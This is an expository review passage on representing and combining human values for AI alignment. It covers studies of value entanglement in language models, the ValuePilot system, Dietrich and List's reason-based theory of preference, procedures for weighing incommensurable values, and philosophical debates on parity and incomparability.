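Models may also use different words than people do. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) offers some evidence from a medical scenario involving gender. "Sexist" was among the five most common words when people condemned a character, but not when GPT-4o or Claude did. The models used more procedural words, such as "gender" and "medical". This count was exploratory and doesn't show whether the models would have denied that the character was sexist.

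### When one judgment leaks into another

Separate scores are useful only if they measure separate things. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) tested whether language models distinguish moral goodness from good grammar and from high prices. They wrote 17 sentences about actions, from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medicine, and made four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. In another set, they varied the price of an irrelevant object, such as a nurse's watch.

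People kept morality and grammar apart, with a correlation of just 0.05 between their two sets of ratings. Many of the models didn't. The table shows how five models' ratings correlated with people's ratings and with actual prices:

| Model | Moral ratings with people's moral ratings | Grammar ratings with people's grammar ratings | Grammar ratings with people's moral ratings | Price ratings with actual prices | Price ratings with people's moral ratings |
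|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |

On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen 2.5 7B rated the grammar of a perfectly grammatical sentence about abandoning children at a rest stop at −3.77, and the grammar of a sentence about funding clean water at 9.29. A developer who tested only the moral ratings would miss this problem, because those are excellent throughout.

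Cho and colleagues didn't see this confusion in large closed models, though some smaller closed ones mixed morality into their price ratings. The grammar results are the stronger evidence, because nobody asked people to rate the sentences about watches for economic value, and it is unclear how well people would have ignored the kidney.

In some of the open models, the team also found the direction in the internal activations that distinguishes descriptions of good acts from descriptions of bad ones, and reversed the activations along it while the model rated prices. In Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised the correlation between the model's ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. This is good evidence that moral information was interfering with the price ratings.

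Leaks like these would distort a reward function. Suppose honesty has a weight of 3 and helpfulness a weight of 2, but each helpfulness score also includes 0.3 times the honesty score. Honesty then has an effective weight of 3.6 instead of the intended 3. Cho and colleagues could detect their leak because morality has nothing to do with grammar, but a leak from honesty into helpfulness would be hard to spot because honest replies often are more helpful.

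### ValuePilot

*ValuePilot* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a working system that judges actions in domestic situations on six separate values, then chooses among the actions. The values are curiosity, energy, safety, happiness, intimacy and fairness. The system scores each action on each value from −1 (strong conflict) to 1 (strong support).

GPT-4 wrote the scenarios, ten possible actions for each, and the scores. In a separate session, it again identified the values in each scenario, and the team discarded any scenario where its two lists of values differed. Four reviewers then removed implausible actions and inconsistent scores, which left 11,938 scenarios and 100,255 actions. The team trained a small network, built on the text encoder of the T5 language model, to predict the scores from the text.

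On scenarios it hadn't seen, the network came within 0.2 of the reference score 66.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for the best of four general-purpose language models. GPT-4 generated the reference scores, the reviewers corrected them, and the network had trained on thousands of similar scores. The test therefore mostly measures how well the network imitates GPT-4's corrected scoring, rather than how well it matches ordinary people's judgments.

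To choose for a particular person, ValuePilot also needs that person's own rating of how important each value is, from 0 to 1. It pushes these ratings towards the extremes to get a number $p'$, and then computes a result for each action and value:

$$r = 0.3\,\bigl(1 - \bigl|\,|\rho| - p'\,\bigr|\bigr) + 0.7\,\rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the network's score for the action. The first term is high when the action involves the value about as much as the person cares about it. The system then adjusts $r$ for how relevant the value is to the scenario. It ranks the actions by comparing every pair on each value and weighting the comparisons by $p'$.

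Because the first term ignores the sign of $\rho$, the formula can, oddly, count safety more heavily than danger. For someone who cares about safety as much as possible, $p'$ is about 1, so an action that scores 0.5 on safety gets an $r$ of 0.5, but one that scores −0.5 gets only −0.2. Such a person would presumably want danger to count at least as heavily as safety.

Luo and colleagues tested the whole system on 40 people, about half of them students, who rated the six values and then ranked the possible actions in 11 scenarios. The team compared how well ValuePilot and several language models predicted each person's rankings from that person's ratings. They also gave the language models definitions of the values and two participants' answers as examples. They then removed parts of ValuePilot to see how much each contributed.

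| System | Similarity to people's rankings | Same first choice |
|---|---|---|
| ValuePilot | 73.2% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5, the best language model tested | 69.2% | 38.0% |
| ValuePilot using $\rho$ in place of $r$ | 68.9% | 43.5% |
| ValuePilot without personal weights | 61.1% | 31.8% |

The similarity score is the average share of actions that two rankings have in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on. A random ranking of ten actions would score 55% on average.

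ValuePilot's lead over GPT-5 is less secure than it looks in the table. Luo and colleagues chose the 0.3 in the formula by searching for the setting that best matched human choices. Without the term that this number controls, ValuePilot ranks actions about as well as GPT-5, though it still does better on first choices. The instructions also told participants to rank the actions in line with their stated values, which favours a system built on those values. People's everyday choices might follow their stated values less closely.

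The gain from personal weights is larger, at 12 points on the similarity score, and easier to believe. It suggests that people's own ratings of the six values help predict what they will choose, at least when they are asked to keep those values in mind.

### Language-model judgments inside a procedure

ValuePilot is already a hybrid, because it feeds judgments learned from a language model into explicit formulas. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a more ambitious hybrid that would embed language models' approximate knowledge of evaluative words in structured models of human thinking. In 2024, they considered language models poor models of people on their own, partly because the models had trouble with concepts built from simpler ones. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but the proposal has other advantages.

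In the fishing story, for example, a language model could estimate how many people would like to use the hook, how many hooks the lake can support, and how bad a collapse would be. Ordinary code would then compare the two imagined worlds. For the woman outside the office, the language model could suggest her possible goals and how likely each one is, and the formula for helpfulness would calculate a score from those estimates. The language model supplies the inputs that a hand-written procedure lacks, and the procedure makes the final score easier to inspect. If the system wrongly approves of John's hook, a developer can check whether it miscounted the interested neighbours or underestimated the harm to the lake.

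A procedure could also help a language model handle small changes in wording. If the procedure always includes a question about what a campaign would achieve, the model has to consider whether the prisoners are guilty before it gives a moral rating, though it could still answer that question badly.

A system can still make mistakes when it splits the judgment into separate questions. When Cho and colleagues asked for ratings of one kind of value at a time, moral content still affected the ratings of other kinds. Errors can also accumulate. If a procedure relies on three answers, each with an independent 90% chance of being right, all three will be right only 73% of the time. A single direct question might be right more often.

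Nobody has a good procedure for concepts such as tact, so a direct question may be the only practical choice. Where a procedure exists, developers can compare both methods on pairs of cases that differ in one respect, like the two versions of the fishing story. If a system's verdict reflects people's reasons for objecting to the hook, it should change when the neighbours become interested and stay the same when only the colour of John's boat changes.

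## A formal model in which reasons generate preferences

People's verdicts on John's fishing hook depended on some properties of the situation and not on others. Standard rational choice theory doesn't represent this dependence. It takes a person's ranking of fully described outcomes as fixed, so new information can change which action the person prefers but never which outcome. In *Where do preferences come from?* (2010; journal version 2013), Dietrich and List propose that people rank options by the properties they focus on, so their preferences can change when their focus does.

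### From properties to preferences

The theory starts with a set $X$ of alternatives, such as cakes, policies or whole states of the world. A property is something that each alternative either has or lacks. Two different properties can belong to exactly the same alternatives. In an election, for example, the candidates over 50 might be the same people as those with 25 years of political experience, and a voter might care about the experience but not the age.

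The motivational state $M$ is the set of properties that matter to a person in a given situation. Dietrich and List call these properties motivationally salient. Someone buying a car might consider whether it is cheap, safe and clean, and ignore whether it would impress the neighbours.

The last ingredient is the weighing relation, written $\ge$, which ranks combinations of properties. If $M_x$ stands for the properties in $M$ that $x$ has, the central definition is:

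$$x \succsim_M y \iff M_x \ge M_y$$

The left-hand side means that the person in state $M$ weakly prefers $x$ to $y$, i.e. likes $x$ at least as much as $y$. This holds exactly when $x$'s salient properties weigh at least as much as $y$'s. Preferences are "property-based" if the same weighing relation determines them in every state the person can be in. The properties in $M_x$ and $M_y$ are then the person's motivating reasons for the preference.

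Dietrich and List illustrate this with four cakes. Cake A is sweet and healthy, B is healthy but not sweet, C is sweet but not healthy, and D is neither. Only sweetness (S) and healthiness (H) can become salient, and the person's weighing relation is:

$$\{S, H\} > \{H\} > \{S\} > \varnothing$$

The table shows which salient properties each cake has in each of the four possible states, and the ranking that follows.

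| State | Cake A | Cake B | Cake C | Cake D | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {S, H} | {S, H} | {H} | {S} | ∅ | A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D |
| {S} | {S} | ∅ | {S} | ∅ | A ∼ C ≻ B ∼ D |
| {H} | {H} | {H} | ∅ | ∅ | A ∼ B ≻ C ∼ D |
| ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | ∅ | A ∼ B ∼ C ∼ D |

Someone thinking only about sweetness prefers cake C to cake B. If the person has a gallstone attack and starts thinking about health, the preference reverses, even though the weighing relation hasn't changed. The model treats a person's ranking of combinations of properties as stable, whereas standard theory treats their ranking of the cakes as stable.

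In state {S, H}, an observer can infer the whole weighing relation from the person's ranking of the four cakes, because the cakes display all four combinations of sweetness and healthiness. An observer who saw the person only in states {S} and {H} would learn that sweetness and healthiness are each better than nothing, but not which of them weighs more.

In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List (2013) leave it to psychologists to say what makes a property salient, but they sketch three possibilities. A property might become salient as soon as the person can conceive of it, only when they understand what it is like, or only when they pay attention to it. For instance, a policy maker might know that an invasion means war but not be moved by this until a survivor describes a war.

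### What the axioms require

A separate preference ranking for each state could in principle be chaotic. Dietrich and List therefore look for conditions under which one weighing relation generates all the rankings. They start with two axioms:

- Axiom 1: only salient properties motivate. If $M_x = M_y$, then $x \sim_M y$, which means that the person is indifferent between $x$ and $y$.
- Axiom 2: new salient properties that neither option has don't change the preference between them. If $M \subseteq M'$ and neither $x$ nor $y$ has any property in $M' \setminus M$, then $x \succsim_M y \iff x \succsim_{M'} y$.

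A possible counterexample to the second axiom involves a man who prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant that serves no alcohol. He then starts to care whether dinner comes with Bordeaux, which puts him in a more refined mood, and he switches to the vegan restaurant. This seems to violate the axiom, because neither place serves wine and so caring about it should not change his preference. Dietrich and List reply that a second property, such as "the food is sophisticated", must have become salient along with the wine, and that the vegan restaurant has this property. Their reply is plausible here, but a modeller who can always add another property after the fact will never have to give up the axiom.

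By Theorem 1, if the set of possible states is intersection-closed, preferences satisfy Axioms 1 and 2 if and only if they are property-based. Intersection-closed means that if two states are possible, so is the state containing only the properties they share.

An adapted version of Dietrich and List's own counterexample shows why the theorem needs this condition. Suppose a lemon cake is sweet and cheap, a plum cake is sweet and fresh, and a rye cake is none of these. The person can be in only three states:

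| State | Ranking |
|---|---|
| {sweet, cheap} | plum ≻ lemon ∼ rye |
| {sweet, fresh} | plum ∼ rye ≻ lemon |
| {sweet, cheap, fresh} | plum ∼ lemon ∼ rye |

Sweetness is the only salient property of the plum cake in the first state and of the lemon cake in the second. The plum cake beats the rye cake in the first state, so sweetness weighs more than nothing, but the lemon cake loses to the rye cake in the second, so sweetness weighs less than nothing. No weighing relation can make sweetness weigh both more and less than nothing, yet these preferences satisfy both axioms.

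Intersection closure adds the missing state, {sweet}. Axiom 2 would then require the person in that state to prefer plum to rye, because neither is cheap, and rye to lemon, because neither is fresh. But Axiom 1 would require indifference between plum and lemon, because both are sweet. The inconsistency would therefore violate the axioms.

Even when the theorem applies, the weighing relation can be strange. Dietrich and List describe someone choosing between a Hummer that is fast and big, a Beetle that is fast and green (environmentally friendly), and a Hybrid that is big and green. These three rankings are all consistent with the axioms:

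| State | Ranking | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| {fast, big} | Hummer ≻ Beetle ≻ Hybrid | Fast outweighs big |
| {big, green} | Hybrid ≻ Hummer ≻ Beetle | Big outweighs green |
| {fast, green} | Beetle ≻ Hybrid ≻ Hummer | Green outweighs fast |

Each ranking is orderly, but the weights form a cycle. If only the differences between two cars were salient when a buyer compared them, the buyer would choose the Beetle over the Hybrid, the Hybrid over the Hummer, and the Hummer over the Beetle. A dealer could use the buyer as a money pump, charging for each swap around the cycle.

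The circle is possible because every car on the market has exactly two of the three properties. If there were also a car that was only fast, one that was only big and one that was only green, a person considering all three properties at once would have to rank those cars consistently, and the circle would disappear. The general condition is that for every possible combination of relevant properties, some alternative has exactly that combination.

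### Whether reasons have separate effects

Axiom 2 doesn't cover new properties that both options have. Suppose someone thinking only about sweetness prefers cake A to cake B, and then starts thinking about health too. Both cakes are healthy, so one might expect the preference to stay the same. Axiom 3 requires this. It replaces the condition in Axiom 2 with a weaker one, that $x$ and $y$ don't differ in any of the newly salient properties:

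$$\text{if } (x \text{ has } P \iff y \text{ has } P) \text{ for every } P \in M' \setminus M, \text{ then } x \succsim_M y \iff x \succsim_{M'} y$$

Theorem 2 concerns sets of states that are subset-closed, which means that if a state is possible, so is every state one can reach by dropping properties from it. If this holds, preferences satisfy Axioms 1 and 3 if and only if a separable weighing relation generates them. A weighing relation is separable if adding the same properties to two combinations never changes which one weighs more:

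$$S_1 \ge S_2 \iff S_1 \cup T \ge S_2 \cup T$$

Here $T$ is any set of properties that doesn't overlap with $S_1$ or $S_2$ and that can occur together with each of them.

The theorem needs subset closure because Axiom 3 compares a state with a smaller one. If a person can be only in state {S, H}, there is nothing to compare, so the axiom holds trivially however the properties interact. But subset closure is quite demanding. It rules out a person for whom health always matters, and one for whom a property matters only when another does. It allows some properties to crowd out others, as when someone offered money for donating blood stops thinking about the people it would help.

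Separability is a substantive claim about how reasons work. Someone might like sweet cakes but suspect that a cake that is both sweet and healthy is full of artificial sweetener. For this person, {S} outweighs ∅ but {H} outweighs {S, H}. Of the two theorems, only Theorem 1 can accommodate such a person. Dietrich and List defend only the weaker Axiom 2 in general, because they don't want to exclude people like this from the start.

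The simplest separable case assigns each property a number and adds the numbers. With 2 for healthy and 1 for sweet, the four combinations score 3, 2, 1 and 0, which reproduces the cake example. A reward function that adds weighted features works the same way if the features are all yes-or-no and always salient.

Holists about reasons deny that reasons generally behave like this. The fact that an act would give someone pleasure usually counts in its favour, but it might count against the act if the act is cruel. Dietrich and List point out that we can say a reason counts for or against something, without mentioning which other reasons are present, only if separability holds.

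### Could the theory explain anything?

Neither the motivational state nor the weighing relation is directly observable, but Dietrich and List argue that the theory makes testable predictions once one adds hypotheses about which states are possible, which observable situations produce them, or how the person weighs properties. This is their reply to the possible objection that a modeller could fit the state and the relation to any behaviour.

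If no more than three properties can be salient at once, each option has one of at most $2^3 = 8$ combinations of salient properties. The person must be indifferent between options with the same combination, so their ranking has at most eight indifference classes. A strict ranking of nine cakes by a person in a single state would refute the hypothesis.

This answers the charge that the theory is unfalsifiable, but the test is very weak. If a modeller is free to choose the three properties, eight levels are enough for any ranking of up to eight options, and most choice experiments use far fewer options. Without a limit on the number of properties, the modeller could give each cake its own property, such as being third from the left, and reproduce any ranking. Separability gives a more useful test, since it implies that adding the same properties to both options shouldn't reverse a preference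 if the motivational state stays the same.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a related problem in *Dietrich and List on reasons*. Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee happens to come in red cups and the tea in blue ones. A model in which the only salient property is the colour of the cup predicts the choice just as well, even though colour isn't the person's reason. One could define the salient properties as the person's reasons, but then the theory couldn't also explain what a reason is.

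An experimenter could rule out the cups by swapping them, but the problem is harder when two properties nearly always occur together, as with the considerate tone and extra detail of the longer flurk reply. Evidence about salience beyond the choices themselves, such as what people looked at or said, would help.

Schwarz also points out that the model omits a very common kind of reason. People often say that they are carrying an umbrella because it is raining, without mentioning that they like staying dry. The rain isn't something they like about carrying an umbrella, and it falls whether they carry one or not. The model represents dryness, which matters for its own sake, but not the rain, which only indicates that an umbrella will keep them dry.

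### New information about fixed preferences

An economist might prefer to keep preferences fixed and explain every apparent change by new information. Perhaps the person who switched from cake C to cake B had learned what sugar does to the body. On this account, "cake C" stood for something like a lottery over fully described outcomes, such as "enjoys the cake and stays well" and "enjoys the cake and falls ill", and the person revised the probabilities.

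Dietrich and List accept that some changes happen this way but doubt that all of them do. Someone who learns by Bayes' rule must already have given some probability to every relevant outcome, and so can't have been unaware of any. Such learning also tends to go in one direction, because it rules possibilities out, so it is hard to use it to explain why someone switches back and forth between two preferences as the situation changes.

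Dietrich and List give the example of a man fighting an alcohol addiction. He stays out of a bar because he predicts that once he is inside, the tempting properties of wine will become salient and reverse his preference for not drinking. If his preferences were fixed and he knew what was in the bar, he could go in and order water. A defender of fixed preferences might reply that he dislikes the struggle to resist, but then the descriptions of the outcomes he ranks must include struggles and whatever else affects his choices. Dietrich and List find it psychologically implausible that people have preferences over so many finely described outcomes.

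Dietrich and List are more sympathetic to another way of keeping preferences fixed, on which people rank options as they perceive them. Someone who can't tell a caffè latte from a flat white perceives them as the same drink and is indifferent, but might prefer one after learning to notice the difference. The weighing relation then becomes a fixed preference over perceived options, and the mathematics stays the same. Choices alone don't show whether this interpretation or the original one is right, and they suggest that psychologists may have to decide.

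### Mental states that nobody observes

Behaviourists in economics reject talk of salience and weighing. They think a preference relation is only a convenient summary of a person's choices, so there is no further fact about which properties mattered to that person.

Dietrich and List argue for the opposite view, mentalism, in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016). Mentalism holds that preferences and beliefs are real phenomena, like the electrons and electromagnetic fields that physicists accept without seeing them. Choices are evidence about these mental states, but the states aren't merely descriptions of the choices.

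Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, illustrate a complaint about the standard theory by imagining asking someone why they became a teacher and not a banker. "Because I preferred it" hardly explains the choice. A better answer would be that they saw teaching as a way to contribute to society and promote learning, saw banking as a way to make money and support the status quo, and ranked the first combination higher.

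The other complaint is that a ranking inferred from a shopper's past choices between yoghurts can't predict how they will rank a new one, because the ranking doesn't include it. But if those choices suggest that low fat and fruit flavour matter most to the shopper, one can predict how they will rank a new low-fat cherry yoghurt.

A behaviourist can also use properties to predict choices, without taking the weighing relation to describe anything in the mind. The argument from prediction therefore supports including properties in the model more strongly than it supports mentalism. The theory doesn't depend on settling the matter. The weighing relation can stand for judgments about which combinations are better, or just for dispositions to prefer some to others, so followers of Hume and their opponents can both use it.

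### Properties in order of priority

Logicians have developed similar models. In 1963, Georg Henrik von Wright distinguished intrinsic preferences, which reflect a person's tastes, from extrinsic ones, which are based on reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preference Logic* (2025) describes recent models of extrinsic preference as having a "two-layer structure", with one layer for the preferences and another for the reasons.

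In *Optimality, Belief and Preference*, Dick de Jongh and Liu take the second layer of their model from optimality theory in linguistics. Properties form a strict sequence from most to least important. To compare two options, a person goes down the sequence to the first property that only one of them has, and prefers that option. With healthiness first and sweetness second, this gives A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D for the four cakes, the same ranking as in state {S, H}. De Jongh and Liu also cover people who have only beliefs about which properties the options have. Their later paper, *Preference, priorities and belief*, extends the model to several people who cooperate or compete.

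The sequence is simple to write down, but it allows no trade-offs. If healthiness comes first, an unhealthy cake ranks below a healthy one even if it is sweet, fresh, cheap and beautiful. Every property also has to count in an option's favour. Dietrich and List show that this approach is a special case of their theory, with a single motivational state and a weighing relation that follows the sequence.

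The two models also describe changes in preference differently. In de Jongh and Liu's model, someone who switches from B to C has changed their priorities or their beliefs, whereas in Dietrich and List's the person may have kept the same weighing relation but stopped thinking about health. If priorities can change freely, the person might later consider both properties and put sweetness first, preferring C to B. The weighing relation from the cake example rules this out, because the person prefers B whenever both properties are salient. Researchers could test this by reminding people of both properties just before they choose.

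### Polite guests and moral theories

Some reasons depend on the situation as well as the option. The 2016 version of the theory therefore adds relational properties, such as being the largest piece of cake on the plate, and context properties, such as the presence of chocolate in the room. Dietrich and List illustrate them with guests choosing from a fruit basket, where taking a fruit counts as polite if it isn't the last one of its kind:

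| Guest | Salient properties | Two small apples and a big banana | The same basket plus a small chocolate-covered pear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonnie | Size | Banana | Banana |
| Pauline | Politeness and size | Apple | Apple |
| William | Politeness and size, but only size when he smells chocolate | Apple | Banana |

William switches from an apple to the banana when a pear is added, even though he doesn't take the pear, so no fixed ranking of fruit can explain his choices. The theory gives him the same weighing relation as Pauline, in which politeness comes before size, and attributes the switch to the chocolate. To prevent arbitrary explanations of this kind, Dietrich and List require that two situations with the same context properties always make the same properties salient, so anyone who says that William's motivation changed has to identify what in the situation changed it.

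Context effects like the ones with pens and cameras could fit this framework, but a modeller would have to specify in advance which properties the extra option makes salient.

The same two components can describe moral theories. In the 2013 papers, Dietrich and List sketch a utilitarian theory, in which the relevant properties are everyone's levels of welfare and the weighing relation ranks outcomes by total welfare. In a theory inspired by John Rawls, the only relevant properties are the resources of the worst-off members of society, and the weighing relation ranks outcomes by how much they have. If the relevant properties are instead the resources of the best-off, the same weighing relation produces a theory that most people would find appalling.

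*What matters and how it matters* (2017) develops this into a general way of representing moral theories in terms of which properties matter and how they matter. Two theories can recommend the same act in every case for different reasons, so a complete list of a theory's verdicts may not identify the theory.

### Wrong reasons and wrong weights

The theory also distinguishes two ways a preference can go wrong. A person can focus on the wrong properties, or focus on the right ones and weigh them badly.

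Dietrich and List imagine a policy maker who supports invading an oil-producing country because it would make oil cheap. No mainstream theory of just war accepts that as a justification, so this person has the wrong reasons. A colleague might think carefully about both the people the war would kill and the price of oil, and decide that the price matters more. This colleague at least counts the deaths as a reason, but weighs them wrongly against the price of oil.

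Both would vote for the invasion, and their recorded preferences would be the same. But they would probably respond differently to a survivor's account of war. If the first policy maker had never thought about the deaths, but would weigh them properly once they became salient, the account might be enough to change the vote. The colleague has already considered the deaths and would need to be convinced that they matter more than oil. Dietrich and List think that deliberation can change which reasons motivate people, but leave open whether it can change how people weigh those reasons.

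The distinction also applies when two people with the same information still disagree. They can ask whether they are considering different properties or weighing the same ones differently. Under standard theory, they can only compromise between their two rankings.

### What counts as healthy

The theory, however, takes the properties as given. The cake example stipulates which cakes are healthy, including Cake B. In the fruit example, Dietrich and List define "polite" as not taking the last fruit of its kind, although politeness is a thick concept and real guests argue about what it requires. In terms of the Evaluate, Commensurate, Decide model, the theory explains how judgments combine into a preference, but it needs a separate account of how people make those judgments.

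An observer who gets the labels wrong will also get the weights wrong. Suppose a woman considers carrot cake healthy because it contains carrots, and chooses it over an unsweetened oat cake. She sees the carrot cake as both healthy and sweet, and the oat cake as only healthy. An observer who thinks carrot cake is sweet and unhealthy would conclude that she cares more about sweetness than health. The observer would then expect her to choose a chocolate cake over the oat cake, but she might well choose the oat cake.

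## How separate values are weighed into one preference

Knowing how someone judges every option on every value isn't enough to tell what they prefer, because they still have to combine those judgments. Combining them is the Commensurate stage of the Evaluate, Commensurate, Decide model. Dietrich and List's weighing relation represents the result of this stage but doesn't explain how people reach it.

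Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention a person who must either stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country with material security but no political freedoms. Suppose a woman in roughly this position has three options and scores each from 0 to 1 on both values (the numbers are invented):

| Option | Political freedom | Material security |
|---|---|---|
| A: stay in her own democracy | 0.90 | 0.20 |
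| B: move to a prosperous autocracy | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| C: move to a poorer democracy | 0.85 | 0.10 |

### Four ways to combine the scores

The simplest procedure is a weighted sum, as in a reward function built on features. Let freedom have weight $w$ and security $1-w$. With $w = 0.6$, A is worth 0.62, C 0.55 and B 0.50, so the woman stays. With $w = 0.4$, B is worth 0.60 and A only 0.48, so she moves to B. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes the same method in self-driving cars, where planning software adds weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress and energy use and picks the path with the best total. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and according to Wang, nobody claims the weights express a defensible view of how to distribute risk.

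A lexicographic order works like de Jongh and Liu's sequence of priorities, in which a less important value matters only when the more important ones are tied. A woman who puts freedom first would leave country A for one that scored 0.91 on freedom and 0 on security.

A constraint sets a minimum for one value while the person maximises another. If the woman wants as much freedom as possible with security of at least 0.15, she stays. If she wants security of at least 0.25, only B qualifies. The minimum matters as much as the weight does in a weighted sum, but it can be easier to defend, for instance as the income needed to feed a child.

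The last procedure uses a range of weights and ranks one option above another only if the first scores higher at every weight in the range. Suppose the woman considers any $w$ from 0.3 to 0.7 reasonable.

| Procedure | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | $w = 0.6$ | A ≻ C ≻ B |
| Weighted sum | $w = 0.4$ | B ≻ A ≻ C |
| Lexicographic order | Freedom first | A ≻ C ≻ B |
| Lexicographic order | Security first | B ≻ A ≻ C |
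| Constraint | Most freedom, security at least 0.15 | A ≻ B, C excluded |
| Constraint | Most freedom, security at least 0.25 | B, A and C excluded |
| Agreement across weights | $w$ from 0.3 to 0.7 | A ≻ C, B unranked against both |

A's lead over C is $0.1 - 0.05w$, which is positive at every weight, so the woman can rule out C. A's lead over B is $1.2w - 0.6$, which runs from −0.24 at $w = 0.3$ to 0.24 at $w = 0.7$. A does at least as well as B only when $w$ is 0.5 or more, so A and B stay unranked and her preferences are incomplete.

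Engineers who don't want to choose weights often list the Pareto-optimal options, meaning those that no other option beats on one value without doing worse on another. For two options, this amounts to letting $w$ range from 0 to 1. The list usually includes too many options. It would keep the country with 0.91 and 0 alongside A, although A wins easily at any weight between 0.3 and 0.7. In a starker example from Wang, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake can both be Pareto-optimal, although nobody finds it hard to choose between them.

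### A small improvement that settles nothing

Suppose the woman's own country introduces a modest unemployment benefit, which raises A's security from 0.20 to 0.25. The new option, A+, is clearly better than A. But it beats B only when $w$ is above about 0.48, so she still has no preference between A+ and B.

This shows that A and B weren't equally good to begin with. If they had been, anything better than A would also have been better than B. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly better legal career doesn't seem better than the musical one either. A large improvement, however, can make one option better. If A's security rose to 0.55, A would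 beat B at every weight in the woman's range.

A standard reward model can't represent someone who prefers A+ to A but has no preference between A and B or between A+ and B. If the model gives A and B the same reward and A+ a higher one, it has to rank A+ above B. A predicted 50% chance of choosing either option doesn't show that the choice is hard, because the model also predicts 50% when two options are equally good.

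People with incomplete preferences can be exploited if they ignore the options they have already given up. The woman might trade A+ for B, since she doesn't prefer either, and then trade B for A for the same reason, ending up with something worse than she started with. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses a money pump of this kind to argue that rational preferences must be complete. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues side with Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen, who reply that people can protect themselves by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down. This rule works, but the woman has to remember that she once had A+, and whether she may trade B for A depends on how she got B.

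### Four readings of the same pattern

Philosophers disagree about what the small-improvement argument has found. The arithmetic of the example is compatible with all of their readings:

| Reading | Is A better than B, worse, or equally good? | What could settle the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | One of these is true, but the woman doesn't know which | More information or thought |
| Vagueness | It is indeterminate which is true | Making "better" more precise |
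| Incomparability | None is true, and no other comparison holds | Nothing about the options, so she can only pick |
| Parity | None is true, but the options are comparable in a fourth way | A commitment to one option |

If the woman is merely ignorant, there is a correct weight and she hasn't worked it out. If it is 0.45, for example, B is better than both A and A+. Many hard decisions are surely like this. Chang (2025), in *Aligning AI with Human Values*, argues that not all are, using the example of someone tasting a jasmine tea and a rooibos. Neither tastes better to this person right now, and making the jasmine slightly tastier wouldn't settle which is better. It's hard to see what information is missing, since the person is the authority on how the teas taste to them. A defender of ignorance would have to say that people can be wrong even about how things taste to them, which isn't absurd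 but is a less natural explanation.

John Broome thinks the problem is vagueness. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't help. Similarly, each weight from 0.3 to 0.7 could be an acceptable way to make "better" precise. A is better than B on some of these weights and worse on others, so "A is better than B" is neither true nor false, whereas on the incomparability reading it is false.

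Broome's main argument can be applied to the example. Suppose A's security rises slowly until A is clearly better than B, and that before this point there is a stretch where it is false that either option is better and false that they are equal. The stretch would presumably have a blurred end, where it is indeterminate whether A is better than B but still false that B is better than A. Broome thinks this combination is impossible, because if A has some claim to be better and B has none, A is better. He concludes that there is no such stretch. The principle he relies on is controversial, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to it. But the vagueness view has the advantage of simplicity, because everyone already accepts that some words are vague.

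Ruth Chang holds that hard choices are usually cases of parity. Two options are on a par if they can be compared, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they don't seem exactly equal. To show that they can still be compared, she describes a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before. The final sculptor is obviously less creative than Mozart, so the two are comparable. Chang thinks that one small step in a single respect can't turn comparable things into incomparable ones, so Mozart must be comparable to every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

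In the migration example, as A's freedom falls, A remains unranked against B until its freedom reaches about 0.56. Just below that, A is worse than B at every weight. Someone who thinks that unranked options are incomparable has to accept that a tiny drop made A comparable to B, which Chang's principle rules out. Chang can say that A and B were comparable all along and that only the relation between them changed. But her principle resembles the reasoning that one hair can't make the difference between bald and not bald, which leads to absurd results when applied repeatedly.

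Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, gives another reason to distinguish parity from ignorance, vagueness and incomparability. In those three cases, she says, nothing about how the options relate rules out tossing a coin, whereas in a genuinely hard choice the relation between the options always rules it out. Her claim fits decisions about foster care, but the high stakes could explain our reluctance to toss a coin there. Wang finds it entirely appropriate to pick at random between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona, a choice that can have the same structure.

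### Whether choices reveal a common scale

Elizabeth Anderson objects to an assumption behind all these numbers, that freedom and security belong on one scale. In *Value in Ethics and Economics*, she argues that comparing the overall worth of two goods makes sense only if the comparison has a practical purpose. Someone torn between her mother's needs and a close friend's will ask what she owes each of them. She can decide without working out which relationship is worth more, and it's unclear what she would do with the answer. The woman choosing a country could likewise ask whether she can feed her children at home and whether she could bear to keep quiet abroad.

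The usual reply is that people do make such choices, and in doing so reveal how they trade the goods off. If the woman stays, she acts as if $w$ were at least 0.5. Institutions have to make such trade-offs too. Wang describes research on allocating donor livers in the United States, in which one possible rule ranks patients nationwide by medical urgency minus a penalty for distance from the donor hospital. Whoever sets the penalty decides how much urgency justifies a longer journey, even if they don't think of it that way.

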